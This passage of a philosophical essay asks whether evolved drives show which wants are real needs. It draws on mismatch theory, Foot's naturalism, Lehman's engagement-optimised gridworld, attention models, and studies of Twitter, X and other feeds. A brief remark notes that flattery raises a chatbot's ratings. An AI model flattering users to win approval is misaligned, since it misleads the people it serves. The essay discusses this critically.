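Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, uses selected effects to define mismatch. An environment is mismatched to an organism if it differs from the ancestral one in a way that stops the organism's traits from producing their selected effects, or makes them worse at it. Cofnas distinguishes four ways this can happen:

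- A trait may fail to develop, as when the drug thalidomide stunts a baby's arms in the womb.
- A trait may develop normally but stop working, as when soot blackened English trees and pale moths no longer matched the bark.
- An animal may misread its surroundings. A jackdaw reared by a person will later court people.
- An animal may read its surroundings correctly but respond in a way that no longer achieves the usual result.

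A wild cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats, and each of these acts has its own drive. In Cofnas's example, an apartment cat acts on these drives separately, stalking shadows, pouncing on string and eating from a dish. Human reproduction also depends on several drives, including one for sex and one for looking after babies, and contraception lets people satisfy the first without engaging the second. People who use it need not be mistaken about anything, whereas saccharin makes the tongue respond as if sugar were present when it isn't.

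Cofnas's definition does not imply that a mismatch is bad. Mice may have mechanisms that evolved to help them escape from cats. In a house without cats, these mechanisms never produce their selected effect, but the mice are better off. The definition is therefore a poor basis for the fifth test. If a drive can fail to do what it evolved to do without harming the animal, its failure is not evidence that the animal wanted the wrong thing.

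Another difficulty is that selection works through a chain of effects. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to fruit and honey, which gave them sugar, which supplied energy when they were short of it, which helped them to survive and have children. Every link helps to explain why the liking spread, so any of them could be called its function. If the function is to obtain sugar, a cola after lunch fulfils it but a diet cola doesn't, even if the diet cola is better for the drinker. If the function is to obtain energy the body lacks, neither drink fulfils it. The same choice arises with sexual desire. If its function is to bring about intercourse, contraception doesn't interfere, but if its function is to bring about conception, contraception defeats it.

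Philosophers of biology have proposed ways of choosing a link, but the conclusion here depends heavily on which link is chosen. The nearest link is getting what the drive responds to, and if that were enough, the gull on its wooden egg would pass. The furthest link is reproduction.

The test also relies on the wrong facts to decide whether a desire is genuine. A desire to hear a choir may serve the function of the capacities behind it if Savage is right about music, but it does not if Pinker is right. It would be strange for anyone to conclude from the outcome of that debate that their love of Bach had or had not been genuine.

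### Fitness, health and mismatch

A better account of mismatch might rescue the test. *Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris, 2019) discusses a definition Morris proposed in 2018, which compares an organism's environment with the best possible one instead of the ancestral one. An organism is mismatched if its fitness is lower than it would be in the environment where its fitness is highest. By this definition, almost anyone who successfully uses contraception to have fewer children is mismatched, because their fitness would be higher where they couldn't get it.

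Morris himself shows why this can't be a guide to health. He asks readers to imagine a childless woman of 30 who has had her fallopian tubes tied and is an only child of only children. Her fitness is close to zero, even counting the descendants of close relatives. Over the next 50 years her health may improve or collapse without changing her fitness. Breast cancer late in life can be devastating yet have little effect on how many descendants a woman leaves. Short-sightedness impairs people's eyesight, but natural selection barely selects against it once they can buy glasses.

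Morris rejects defining a separate kind of mismatch by comparing an environment with the one in which an organism would be healthiest. He argues that health is not a single quantity that can be maximized, and that a definition without fitness has little to do with evolution. He prefers to treat mismatch as a rule of thumb for finding hypotheses. A doctor puzzled by a modern disease can look at how life has changed since the Stone Age, then test whether one of those changes is responsible. This seems a sensible use of the idea, but the evidence that something is harmful then comes from medicine.

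Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, think philosophers have been trying to fix a concept that didn't need fixing. They object that under Morris's definition, rainforests are badly mismatched to the nitrogen-poor soils in which they evolved, since almost any plant would do better with fertiliser. The definition also equates being mismatched with being poorly adapted, so mismatch can no longer explain why an organism is poorly adapted. They argue that mismatch has a precise meaning in evolutionary medicine: the environment has changed too much or too fast for organisms to keep up by any available means, including evolving over many generations, developing differently when young, and adjusting the body from hour to hour.

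Bourrat and Griffiths use this to answer Cofnas about the mice. Mice have always lived in a patchwork of places with and without cats. In a safe house they are less frightened, and over a generation or two they develop lower levels of stress hormones and explore more. The mice are adapting successfully, so there is no mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths add that mismatch reduces fitness under every definition they have found in the scientific literature.

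They are persuasive about the science. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, also explain why some mismatch would occur even in an unchanged world. A water flea that detects chemicals from predators uses resources to grow armour. If it then ends up in a pool without predators, it has wasted those resources, even though the rule it followed worked correctly. Cues are never perfectly reliable, so even the best rule produces errors at a predictable rate. A drive can therefore mislead an animal even in the environment where it evolved.

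Their theory is less helpful for distinguishing genuine wants, as their own general formula shows. Let *P* be an organism's observable traits, *E*ₘ the environment it is in, and *E*ᵣ the environment used for comparison. Let *f* measure how well it does. The organism is mismatched when

*f*(*P*, *E*ₘ) < *f*(*P*, *E*ᵣ).

Biologists usually let *f* stand for fitness, which makes contraception a mismatch compared with life before it. If *f* stands for welfare, contraception may be an improvement. The formula works with either, so it can't be used to choose between them. Researchers who want to explain how organisms evolved have good reason to choose fitness, but that is not a reason for a couple to have more children.

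### Reproduction or welfare

The function test therefore faces a dilemma. If the function of a drive is to promote reproduction, the test gives the wrong answer about contraception. It would also count a man's wish to donate sperm as often as possible among the most genuine wants he could have. Donating sperm could raise a man's reproductive fitness more than almost anything else he could do in the same amount of time, yet many sperm banks have to pay donors. It would be odd to tell men who don't donate that they are neglecting a need.

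If the function of a drive is instead to promote welfare, the answers improve, but only because someone has already defined welfare, and the aim was to derive that definition from biology.

The conflict extends beyond unusual modern choices. Bourrat and Griffiths note that no single diet is best for an animal in every respect, because the mix of nutrients that gives the longest life differs from the mix that gives the most offspring. In a 2015 study of mice kept on 25 diets, Samantha Solon-Biet and colleagues found that males lived longest on a diet with 13 times as much carbohydrate as protein, but their sperm counts were highest when the two were equal. An appetite shaped by selection will settle on a compromise that reflects what helped past animals reproduce, so even one that works perfectly will not necessarily lead to the longest life.

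One possible way out is to weaken the link between fitness and actual children. Biologists commonly define fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce rather than as success in doing so. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was luckier but no fitter. Bloomfield (2021), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, argues that fitness in this sense is compatible with a good life without children. A celibate monk can have all the capacities that help people survive and reproduce and choose not to use some of them.

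This works for the monk and perhaps for a woman who could stop taking the pill, but not for Morris's woman with her tubes tied, who has given up much of the propensity itself. If her life is going well, it must be for reasons other than her fitness.

### Goodness in a form of life

Some philosophers accept that natural selection does not ground human needs and turn to a different part of biology. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that living things can be good or defective according to how their species lives. Deep roots are good in an oak because an oak needs them to live as oaks do. Foot thought that justice and kindness are good in people in the same sense. Philosophers call this view *neo-Aristotelian naturalism* because the idea comes from Aristotle.

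Foot built on the work of the American philosopher Michael Thompson, which Moosavi explains in detail in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. Thompson drew attention to sentences like those in nature documentaries, such as "bobcats breed in the spring". This sentence describes the life characteristic of bobcats, without implying that all or even most of them breed then. A bobcat that never breeds in the spring is to that extent defective. Foot added that lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature plays a part in the characteristic life of the species. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a peacock without one is defective. In Foot's view, the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no comparable part, so a blue tit without it would not be defective.

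On this account, a function depends on how members of a species live now, not on their evolutionary history, so Foot can answer the question of contraception. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be. As she put it, "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". People live by reasoning about what to do, and someone may have good reason to put their work before a family.

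Foot's view of ethics suggests a test for wants, though she didn't offer one herself. A want would be genuine if satisfying it has a place in a good human life. Friendship, food and music pass easily, and so does sex without reproduction. These answers are much better than the reproductive test's, but critics doubt that they come from biology.

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, argues that Foot has no good way of finding out what anything is for. Male crickets of many species give their mates a parcel of food, and biologists once disagreed about whether its function was to provide for the young or to prolong mating. They traced the habit's ancestry and measured how the size of the parcel affected the transfer of sperm, and found that in most crickets the parcel serves to prolong mating. Unlike Thompson's sentences about how crickets live, selected effects give such questions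 answers that experiments can check.

Millum then considers what would follow if Foot adopted the evolutionary meaning of function. Natural selection doesn't make deer as fast as possible, because speed has drawbacks, such as smaller reserves of fat. It wouldn't make people as honest as possible either. Someone who always broke promises would soon lose everyone's trust, but always keeping them would mean missing the gains from cheating strangers who will never return. So the well-functioning human would keep promises to friends and break some other promises. Few people would accept that as a standard of goodness, and Millum concludes that "functioning well" and "morally good" mean different things.

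The same argument applies to wants. A desire to cheat a stranger when nobody will find out may be serving the function it evolved for. It would then be genuine under the function test, but that is hardly a reason to satisfy it.

Foot's defenders reply that Millum has changed the subject, since Foot explicitly distinguished her functions from evolutionary ones. They hold that people know what is good in a human life by reasoning well about how to live, not by studying evolutionary history. In *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*, Odenbaugh (2017) argues that this leaves them with two bad options. They can accept the scientific account of function and revise their moral judgements in ways they would find appalling, or keep their judgements and believe in purposes in nature that science doesn't recognise. He thinks including cultural evolution doesn't help, because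 customs can spread by benefiting those who practise them at other people's expense. What cultural evolution favours may therefore be as unjust as what genetic evolution favours.

### Functions that keep a body going

Moosavi, who defends Foot's approach, agrees with the critics that it can't ignore science. Everyday talk about bobcats may be as unreliable as the everyday belief that a moving object needs a constant push. If oaks and bobcats have a good of their own, that idea should be useful to biologists.

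Researchers who study how bodies work often want to know what an organ contributes now, not why it evolved. Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* argues that the *organisational account* of function therefore fits their work better than the selected-effects account. A living thing constantly repairs and renews its own parts, and on the organisational account a part's function is what it contributes to that upkeep. The heart sends blood to the body's cells, including its own, and so helps to maintain both the animal and itself.

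The philosopher Justin Garson observed a problem with this account, which is that panic disorder also maintains itself. One attack makes a person worry about the next, and the worry helps to bring it on. Yet doctors regard the disorder as something going wrong, and nobody thinks the worry's function is to keep the disorder going. According to Moosavi, the difference is that a heartbeat benefits something and the worry doesn't. She uses this difference to argue that biologists can't say what has a function, in this sense, without some idea of what it is for an organism to do well.

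If she is right, Odenbaugh poses a false choice, because an organism's good is already part of the science. Her account also fits the case of the traveller with the cinnamon roll. Hunger helps maintain the body by making people eat when they are short of energy, and eating the roll after lunch does not help maintain it.

The function of sexual desire is unclear on the simplest version of the organisational account, because a person can live to 90 in good health without sex. Some supporters add that a trait can also have a function by helping organisms of its kind to reproduce. But that makes reproduction part of the standard again, which brings back the wrong answer about contraception.

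Moosavi would presumably say that a good human life involves more than keeping the body in working order, and that sex, friendship and music may all be part of it. But she also holds that a full account of an organism's flourishing lies outside biology, and that for humans it depends on practical reasoning. On her view, a doctor who says what a heart is for already assumes that the patient has a good to protect. The couple deciding whether to have children will therefore have to work out their own good without the doctor's help.

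## A simulated agent whose needs are known

All the tests so far relied at some point on a disputed judgement about what people need. A simulation avoids this dispute because its builder decides what the agent needs and can check at every step whether the agent has it. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses one to study what happens to an agent when an optimiser redesigns the agent's surroundings to keep it engaged.

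### Maslow's gridworld

In the simulation, a single agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid. Lehman gave the agent five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. Each need has a level between 0 and 100, which falls by 1 at every step. The agent attends to the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy, so it looks for company only once it has food and safety. Lehman wanted an example of needs that can differ from what an agent chooses, and he doesn't claim that Maslow was right about people.

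Some squares contain a source that meets one of the needs. Each source has a *salience*, which is how attractive it is to the agent, and a *replenishment rate*, which is how fast it satisfies the need. At the normal rate of 1, a source adds 7 units a step. The agent remembers the sources it has found and, ignoring their replenishment rates, goes to the most salient one for its current need, or to the nearest if several are equally salient. It stays there until the need is full or a lower need runs out. Salience corresponds to a cue such as sweetness, and replenishment to the benefit that the cue once signalled.

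Lehman's first experiment compared supportive and adversarial worlds. In the supportive worlds, more salient sources satisfied the agent faster. In the adversarial worlds, he added sources of belonging that were highly salient but slow to satisfy the agent, to represent things like a social media feed, which may soothe a lonely person without giving them company. He measured flourishing as the average number of the agent's five needs that were met at a time. Agents in the adversarial worlds were more engaged but flourished less, and the slower the added sources were, the less the agents flourished.

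### Why a weak source holds the agent longer

Suppose a need is 12 units short and decays by 1 unit a step.

| Units the source restores per step | Net gain per step | Steps to fill the need |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

A source that restores *r* units a step fills a shortfall of *D* in *D*/(*r* − 1) steps, because the need drains by one unit a step while the agent waits. Halving the source's strength from 4 to 2 therefore triples the length of the visit, whereas without decay it would only double it. A designer who earned money for every step the agent stayed would earn much more with the weaker source.

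In Lehman's world, an ordinary source adds 7 units per step while the need loses 1, so it fills an empty need in about 17 steps. One of his adversarial sources has a replenishment rate of 0.25, so it adds only 1.75 units per step, a net gain of 0.75, and would take 134 steps to fill an empty need. The agent can't stay that long, because even a full lower need runs out after 100 steps. It therefore leaves to find food or safety before it has had enough company, and later returns to the same source. It seldom has time for esteem or self-actualisation.

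This result depends on the agent remembering how attractive a source was but not how well the source satisfied it. An agent that learned from experience, as the mice did when they came to prefer sugar to sweetener, would soon abandon the adversarial sources. The simulation is therefore a better model of cases in which people can't easily tell which source caused the shortfall.

### Optimising for engagement

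In the second experiment, Lehman used a *genetic algorithm*, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to design the sources. At the start, the additional belonging sources were identical to the ordinary ones. The algorithm kept 30 versions of the world at a time, scored them, discarded the worse half and replaced it with mixed or slightly altered copies of the better half. It could change the number of sources of each kind, as well as the salience and replenishment rate of the additional belonging sources. The agent followed the same rules throughout.

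When the search optimised for flourishing, it produced belonging sources that were attractive and fast. Engagement rose as well, because agents spent less time wandering and more time meeting their needs. When the search optimised for engagement, engagement and flourishing rose together at first but then diverged. The search ended with worlds full of attractive belonging sources that hardly satisfied the agent. A typical world had few sources of self-actualisation but many for the lower needs, so the agent could meet those needs quickly and return to the belonging sources. In a separate set of shorter searches, agents met an average of 2.38 needs in worlds optimised for engagement and 3.40 in worlds optimised for flourishing.

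The early agreement probably arose because there are two ways to make an agent spend more time at sources. Providing more sources helps the agent by reducing the time it spends wandering, while satisfying it more slowly harms it. Once the agent hardly wanders at all, only the second way is left. Engagement was a fair guide to flourishing in the original world, before anyone had selected anything for engagement. Economists call this pattern *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

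### Search without a theory

The genetic algorithm had no information about needs, drives or evolution. It received a single score for each world and kept the worlds with the highest scores. Suppose a random change lowers a belonging source's replenishment rate from 1 to 0.9. Filling an empty need there now takes 19 steps instead of 17, so that world scores higher and is more likely to survive. A further drop to 0.8 lengthens the visit to 22 steps. Each small reduction raises the score immediately, so the algorithm can find low rates without planning ahead. Salience is even easier to exploit, because the agent always goes to the most salient source it knows, even if that source is only slightly more salient than the others.

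The drive is part of the agent and has measurable effects, so anyone who can vary the agent's surroundings and measure the results can find it by trial and error. Natural selection produced the cuckoo chick's call through a similar process, and a company can find its users' drives by testing versions of its feed.

However, how much Lehman's algorithm could harm the agent depended on the options he gave it, and he let it change salience and replenishment separately. If attractive sources had always offered fast replenishment, the same search would have had much less scope to do harm.

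### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who, unlike Lehman's agent, considers beforehand whether a visit will be worth the time. The platform in the model is meant to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although some of the guests who emptied it were hoping the host would take it away.

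The model divides the user into *system 1*, which is impulsive, and *system 2*, which considers what the user wants overall. The user views one item after another. While the user is still interested, each item is worth *v* on average to system 2, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the user's interest continues with probability *q*. Separately, each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the content's *moreishness*.

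The user wants to see 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the user would like to leave but keeps going until an item fails to trigger the impulse, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The expected length of a session is therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and its expected value to the user is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away, so both quantities are zero. For example, suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform increases only moreishness.

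| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement peaks at 15 items, when *p* is 10/11 and the session is worth nothing to the user. If *p* rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the peak is always where the session's value to the user is zero. They think this abrupt switch from peak use to none resembles people going "cold turkey" by deleting an account they have been using heavily. The freedom to leave protects such users from a session that is worse than staying away, but it doesn't guarantee them anything better. Even this protection can fail on a platform like those in the students' product market trap, where other people's use leaves anyone who stays away worse off.

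The platform might instead make its content interesting for longer. If *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* stays at zero, the user views 10 items and gets a value of 20. Leaving *q* at 0.8 and raising *p* to 5/6 also produces 10 items, but the value is only 5. The platform observes the same average session length either way. The values differ because an extra item that the user wanted adds *v* − *W*, whereas an extra item viewed on impulse subtracts *W*.

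Engagement can also mislead when there is no impulse involved. Suppose people come to learn how to mend a tap, and the platform offers a long series of videos where one short video would do. With *v* at 1.5, *q* at 0.9 and *p* at zero, they view 10 items and get a value of 5, whereas in the original case they viewed 5 items and got 10. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content, or hold people's interest for longer while being worth less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value, which they compare to refilling a bowl of salad.

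Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case value can rise with engagement for a while before it falls, as flourishing did in Lehman's second experiment. However, Lehman's agent either has its needs met or doesn't, whereas value in the two-system model is whatever system 2 judges it to be. The two-system model therefore has the same difficulty with unrealistic plans as the endorsement test.

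### Ranked feeds on Twitter and X

Neither model can show whether an actual feed is more like chips or salad. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a broad goal such as entertaining people doesn't help platforms decide which post to show next, so they rely on signals they can measure. To test those signals, researchers have to compare them with something else.

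Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

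Overall, people liked the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the platform with the ranked feed. For this feed, then, extra time was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, but it agreed weakly with what they said they wanted from tweets in general.

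Milli and colleagues then used the participants' answers to build a third feed from the same tweets. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common as before. A feed that gives people what they say they want could therefore leave them with a narrower view of politics. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform could probably find more civil posts from the other side.

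In a newer study of the same platform, now called X, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used people's broad values as the standard (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). They asked 715 American users how much they cared about values such as tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ranking promoted values that ran slightly against the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

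Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, yet X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those too. This would be an example of an optimiser promoting what provokes a strong response rather than what people prefer. The researchers haven't tested the explanation experimentally, and their records of individual engagement came from only 149 people.

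*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a general theory of such gaps. Lerman defines *functional misalignment* as a structural mismatch between what an algorithm optimises and what people want, need or value. The mismatch is "functional, not intended", because the algorithm is doing what its designers built it to do. She argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from the reactions. What the system shows people then affects their behaviour, which becomes new training data. This feedback can turn small biases into large ones across millions of users.

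Lerman connects this with evolutionary mismatch. People evolved to watch and imitate successful members of their group, which was a fast way to learn useful skills. A feed can exploit this tendency by showing teenagers one idealised body after another, because such pictures hold their attention. She argues that more accurate prediction would only make the system better at producing the same reactions.

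Her paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments. It treats wants, needs and values as one side of a single gap, though they can differ. Milli's participants said what they wanted and Epstein's said what they valued, but neither study established what anyone needed. Not every gap of this kind depends on an evolved drive for a particular sort of content. Lerman cites an experiment in which people chose songs from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early became more visible and so more popular, and different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups.

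### What might narrow the gap

Both models assume the gap they display. Lehman built a world in which attractiveness and benefit could differ, and Kleinberg and his co-authors included a number for moreishness. Lehman calls his results intuitive "given the assumptions". The models show how a gap could arise and what would widen it, but its size on any real platform has to be measured.

Companies have some reason to keep the gap small, since dissatisfied users may leave. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and several universities. They report that when YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, people were watching 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but by three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed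 several measures of quality from the ranking for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after an experiment of one or two weeks, so part of the gap may come from measuring too soon.

A longer experiment still measures use, and the regular slot-machine players Schüll studied also kept coming back. Surveys add different information, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used people's answers about individual posts. Most users never answer, so the platforms have to predict what they would say. One platform reported that its predictions correlated with actual answers at only about 0.2. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest also asking people how long they had meant to stay, and watching for changes that lengthen sessions while fewer people choose to visit.

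Lehman also tried a measure in which a language model read an account of the simulated agent's activities and judged whether the agent was growing as a person. Worlds optimised for a favourable verdict met an average of 3.60 needs, slightly more than worlds optimised directly for flourishing. An indirect measure shouldn't beat the real one in a thorough search, so the difference probably reflects how short these searches were. Still, the result suggests that a measure closer to the need can do much better than engagement, at least when the account is accurate.

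Competition is a less reliable remedy. In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), Ichihashi and Kim model a market where a more addictive service is less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. They find that competition can make users worse off. In a 2021 draft, they explain that when attention is scarce, each firm makes its service more addictive to draw attention from its rivals. Firms that can charge for the service choose less addictive designs, but users may still be better off with a free one. Competition can also help users. In the model presented in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a rival's switch to more addictive content can lead a platform to show fewer ads.

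The best test of a different objective on real platforms is a six-month experiment reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five alternative rankings that favoured constructive posts or reliable news. Compared with a control group, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Hostility between Democrats and Republicans fell by about 0.03 standard deviations.

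These changes in use are small enough to suggest that a platform could choose a different objective without losing much engagement. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings were mostly meant to reduce political hostility rather than to meet users' needs directly. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still had their usual feeds on their phones.

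## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anyone who wants a platform or a food company to serve people's needs has to know which of their wants reflect needs. Biology seemed able to settle this, because nobody invented hunger or curiosity to make money. The cases count against that hope, and together they support a short argument:

1. Drives respond to cues, not directly to the benefits that the cues once signalled.
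2. Products can supply a cue without its benefit.
3. The want that such a product arouses comes from the same drive as a want for the original benefit.
4. So the fact that a want comes from an evolved drive does not show that it is a want for something needed.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that drives respond to cues has the strongest experimental support. Gull chicks peck at a striped rod that can't feed them, and mice learn to prefer a modified glucose their bodies can't burn. The claim explains less about people, who can also act on what they know. A hiker who isn't hungry packs lunch without any cue prompting her, because she knows she will be hungry later.

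Saccharin is the clearest case of a cue without its benefit. Cola and news feeds fit less well because cola does deliver sugar and a feed does deliver information, though often to someone who has no use for more of either. The argument still works for these products, but its premise has to be that the cue no longer predicts a benefit to that person at that moment.

It is harder to show that the old and new wants come from the same drive. People post sooner on Instagram when likes arrive faster, much as rats press levers faster for food. That could reflect a general ability to learn from rewards rather than an evolved drive for approval. Soft, ultra-processed food may not increase appetite at all. People may overeat it because they can swallow it quickly, before the signal to stop eating takes effect.

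Saccharin alone is enough to refute the claim that every want with evolved roots is a want for something needed. But it doesn't show that a want's origin is no evidence of need. Suppose a forager comes across something sweet 100 times a year, craves it every time, and needs the energy on 90 of those occasions. The craving then coincides with a need 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that shops add another 400 encounters, and that the person craves the sweet food each time but needs the energy on only 20 of them. The craving now coincides with a need on 110 occasions out of 500, or 22 per cent, although the drive hasn't changed and each craving may feel the same. How strongly a want's origin indicates a need therefore depends on who supplies the cues and how often.

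### The five tests side by side

The table below applies the five proposed tests to wants from the human cases. "Yes" means that the want passes as genuine.

| Want | Natural limit | Endorsed on reflection | Harm if unmet | Measured satisfaction | Evolved function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sweet snack after lunch | Yes, but the product can shift it | Varies | No | At the time | Depends which function one picks |
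| Another spin on a slot machine | None clear | Varies | No | Doubtful | No |
| More time on a feed | None clear | Partly | Not usually | Doubtful | Partly |
| More likes | None clear | Varies | Not usually | No clear effect | Only if likes bring allies |
| An account on the network that friends use | Yes, one is enough | Divided | Yes, if leaving isolates the person | Slightly better without | Partly |
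| An evening with an AI companion | Unclear | Often | Unclear | At first | No, if the function is to gain allies |
| Contraception | Yes | Yes | Yes, if pregnancy would do harm | Probably | No, if the function is conception |
| Music | None clear | Yes | Not usually | Yes | Disputed |

No column in the table separates the wants that most people would defend from those they would question. The natural-limit test groups music with slot machines, and the evolved-function test can add contraception to that group. The harm test also gives much the same result for music and slot machines. That result is correct about what people need, but it doesn't show which unneeded things are worth having. Endorsement and satisfaction are better guides to that, although they vary from person to person and from week to week.

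This pattern exists partly because sellers can change most of what the tests measure. A softer texture changes when people feel full, and flattery raises a chatbot's ratings. A network can make leaving it harmful, and people who grow up with a product may learn to approve of it. Sellers can't change what a drive evolved to do, but drives didn't evolve to promote anyone's welfare either.

### Sugar, novelty and approval

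The desire for sugar is the easiest of these to judge, because the body can use only a limited amount of energy. Researchers can estimate how much energy a person needs and compare that with how much they eat, without asking what the person enjoys or approves of.

Novelty has no comparable limit, since the body stores no surplus of information. Another hour on a feed displaces whatever else the person would have done, which may matter a great deal to a student with an exam tomorrow and very little to a patient in a waiting room. Nobody could sensibly recommend a daily amount of news, as a dietitian can for sugar. Late-night scrolling does cut into sleep, and the body can only lose so much of it, but a gripping novel can do that too.

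Approval depends on what other people do. Someone can cut down on sugar whatever the neighbours eat, but leaving a social network is harder while friends are still on it. False approval is also hard to detect. People can test advice on mending a tap by trying it, but they may not learn who would help them in a crisis until they have one.

These differences affect which remedies would help. Smaller cans reduce how much sugar a person drinks at once, and a feed that ends gives people a chance to decide whether to continue, but neither gets a student out of a product market trap.

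### Needs and satisfiers

Some defenders of the appeal to biology could accept the whole argument but deny that it matters. They hold that biology fixes a few general needs, such as food, and that products like bread, cola and cinnamon rolls merely compete to meet them. On this view, Galbraith and Hayek were right to treat hunger as something no seller invented, even though a seller can make a traveller want a particular roll.

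The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef set out this position in a chapter of *Human Scale Development* (1991) written with Antonio Elizalde and Martin Hopenhayn. The book is about development policy in Latin America, and its model is still fairly widely used, according to *Understanding Max-Neef's Model of Human Needs as a Practical Toolkit* (2023). The model lists nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. It classes food and shelter as satisfiers of the need for subsistence, not as needs themselves.

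In Max-Neef's model, fundamental needs are the same in every culture and change only as slowly as the species evolves, while satisfiers change with history and circumstances. Max-Neef admits there is too little evidence to be certain that the needs are constant, and relies partly on common sense. A satisfier can meet several needs at once, as when a mother who breastfeeds gives her baby protection and affection as well as food. It can also meet one need at the expense of others. Max-Neef thinks commercial television does this, by providing leisure in a way that hinders understanding and creation.

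A *pseudo-satisfier* gives people "a false sense of satisfaction of a given need". Advertising, propaganda or other persuasion usually creates the demand for it. Max-Neef's examples include status symbols and fashions, which seem to meet the need for identity, and prostitution, which seems to meet the need for affection. Followers and chatbots may also give people a false sense that a need has been met.

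It is hard to tell a pseudo-satisfier from a real one. Max-Neef wants a list of needs broad enough for every conceivable satisfier to match at least one of them, so matching a need doesn't show that a product really satisfies it. His examples under idleness include games, spectacles and recklessness, so a slot machine could match that need. His examples under affection include relationships with nature, and loving a garden may well be good for someone even though the garden doesn't love them back. The general need for affection therefore can't rule out a chatbot on the ground that it doesn't love its user back.

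Some verdicts seem to depend on something other than the need in question. Max-Neef lists charity as a pseudo-satisfier of subsistence, yet a loaf from a charity feeds people as well as a loaf from a shop. He may reasonably object that charity makes people dependent, but that concern is about freedom rather than subsistence.

Soper notes in her review of Doyal and Gough that the more abstractly someone states a universal need, the fewer people will disagree, but the less the statement helps in deciding what to provide. The need for company is an example.

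| Description of the need | What could meet it |
|---|---|
| To feel connected | Friends, followers, a chatbot, a television series |
| To have people who care about you | Friends and family, including some who live far away |
| To have someone who would notice if you fell ill | Friends, family or neighbours in regular contact |
| To be in the group where your friends make plans | Whichever app they use |

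Each description excludes something that the one above it allows, and each exclusion needs a justification. For example, excluding a chatbot requires showing that feeling connected isn't enough. The general need for connection doesn't show this, but evidence that people die younger when no one cares about them might, as might an argument about what makes a life good.

Doyal and Gough try to find a level of description that is both universal and useful. They hold that everyone needs health and autonomy, and they specify what satisfiers must be like, anywhere in the world, to provide them. Their list includes nutritious food and significant primary relationships, so a diet of cola or a thousand followers would not qualify. Soper explains that they also use Sweden's level of provision as a practical standard for judging other countries, because Sweden had the best average results on the welfare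 statistics they compared.

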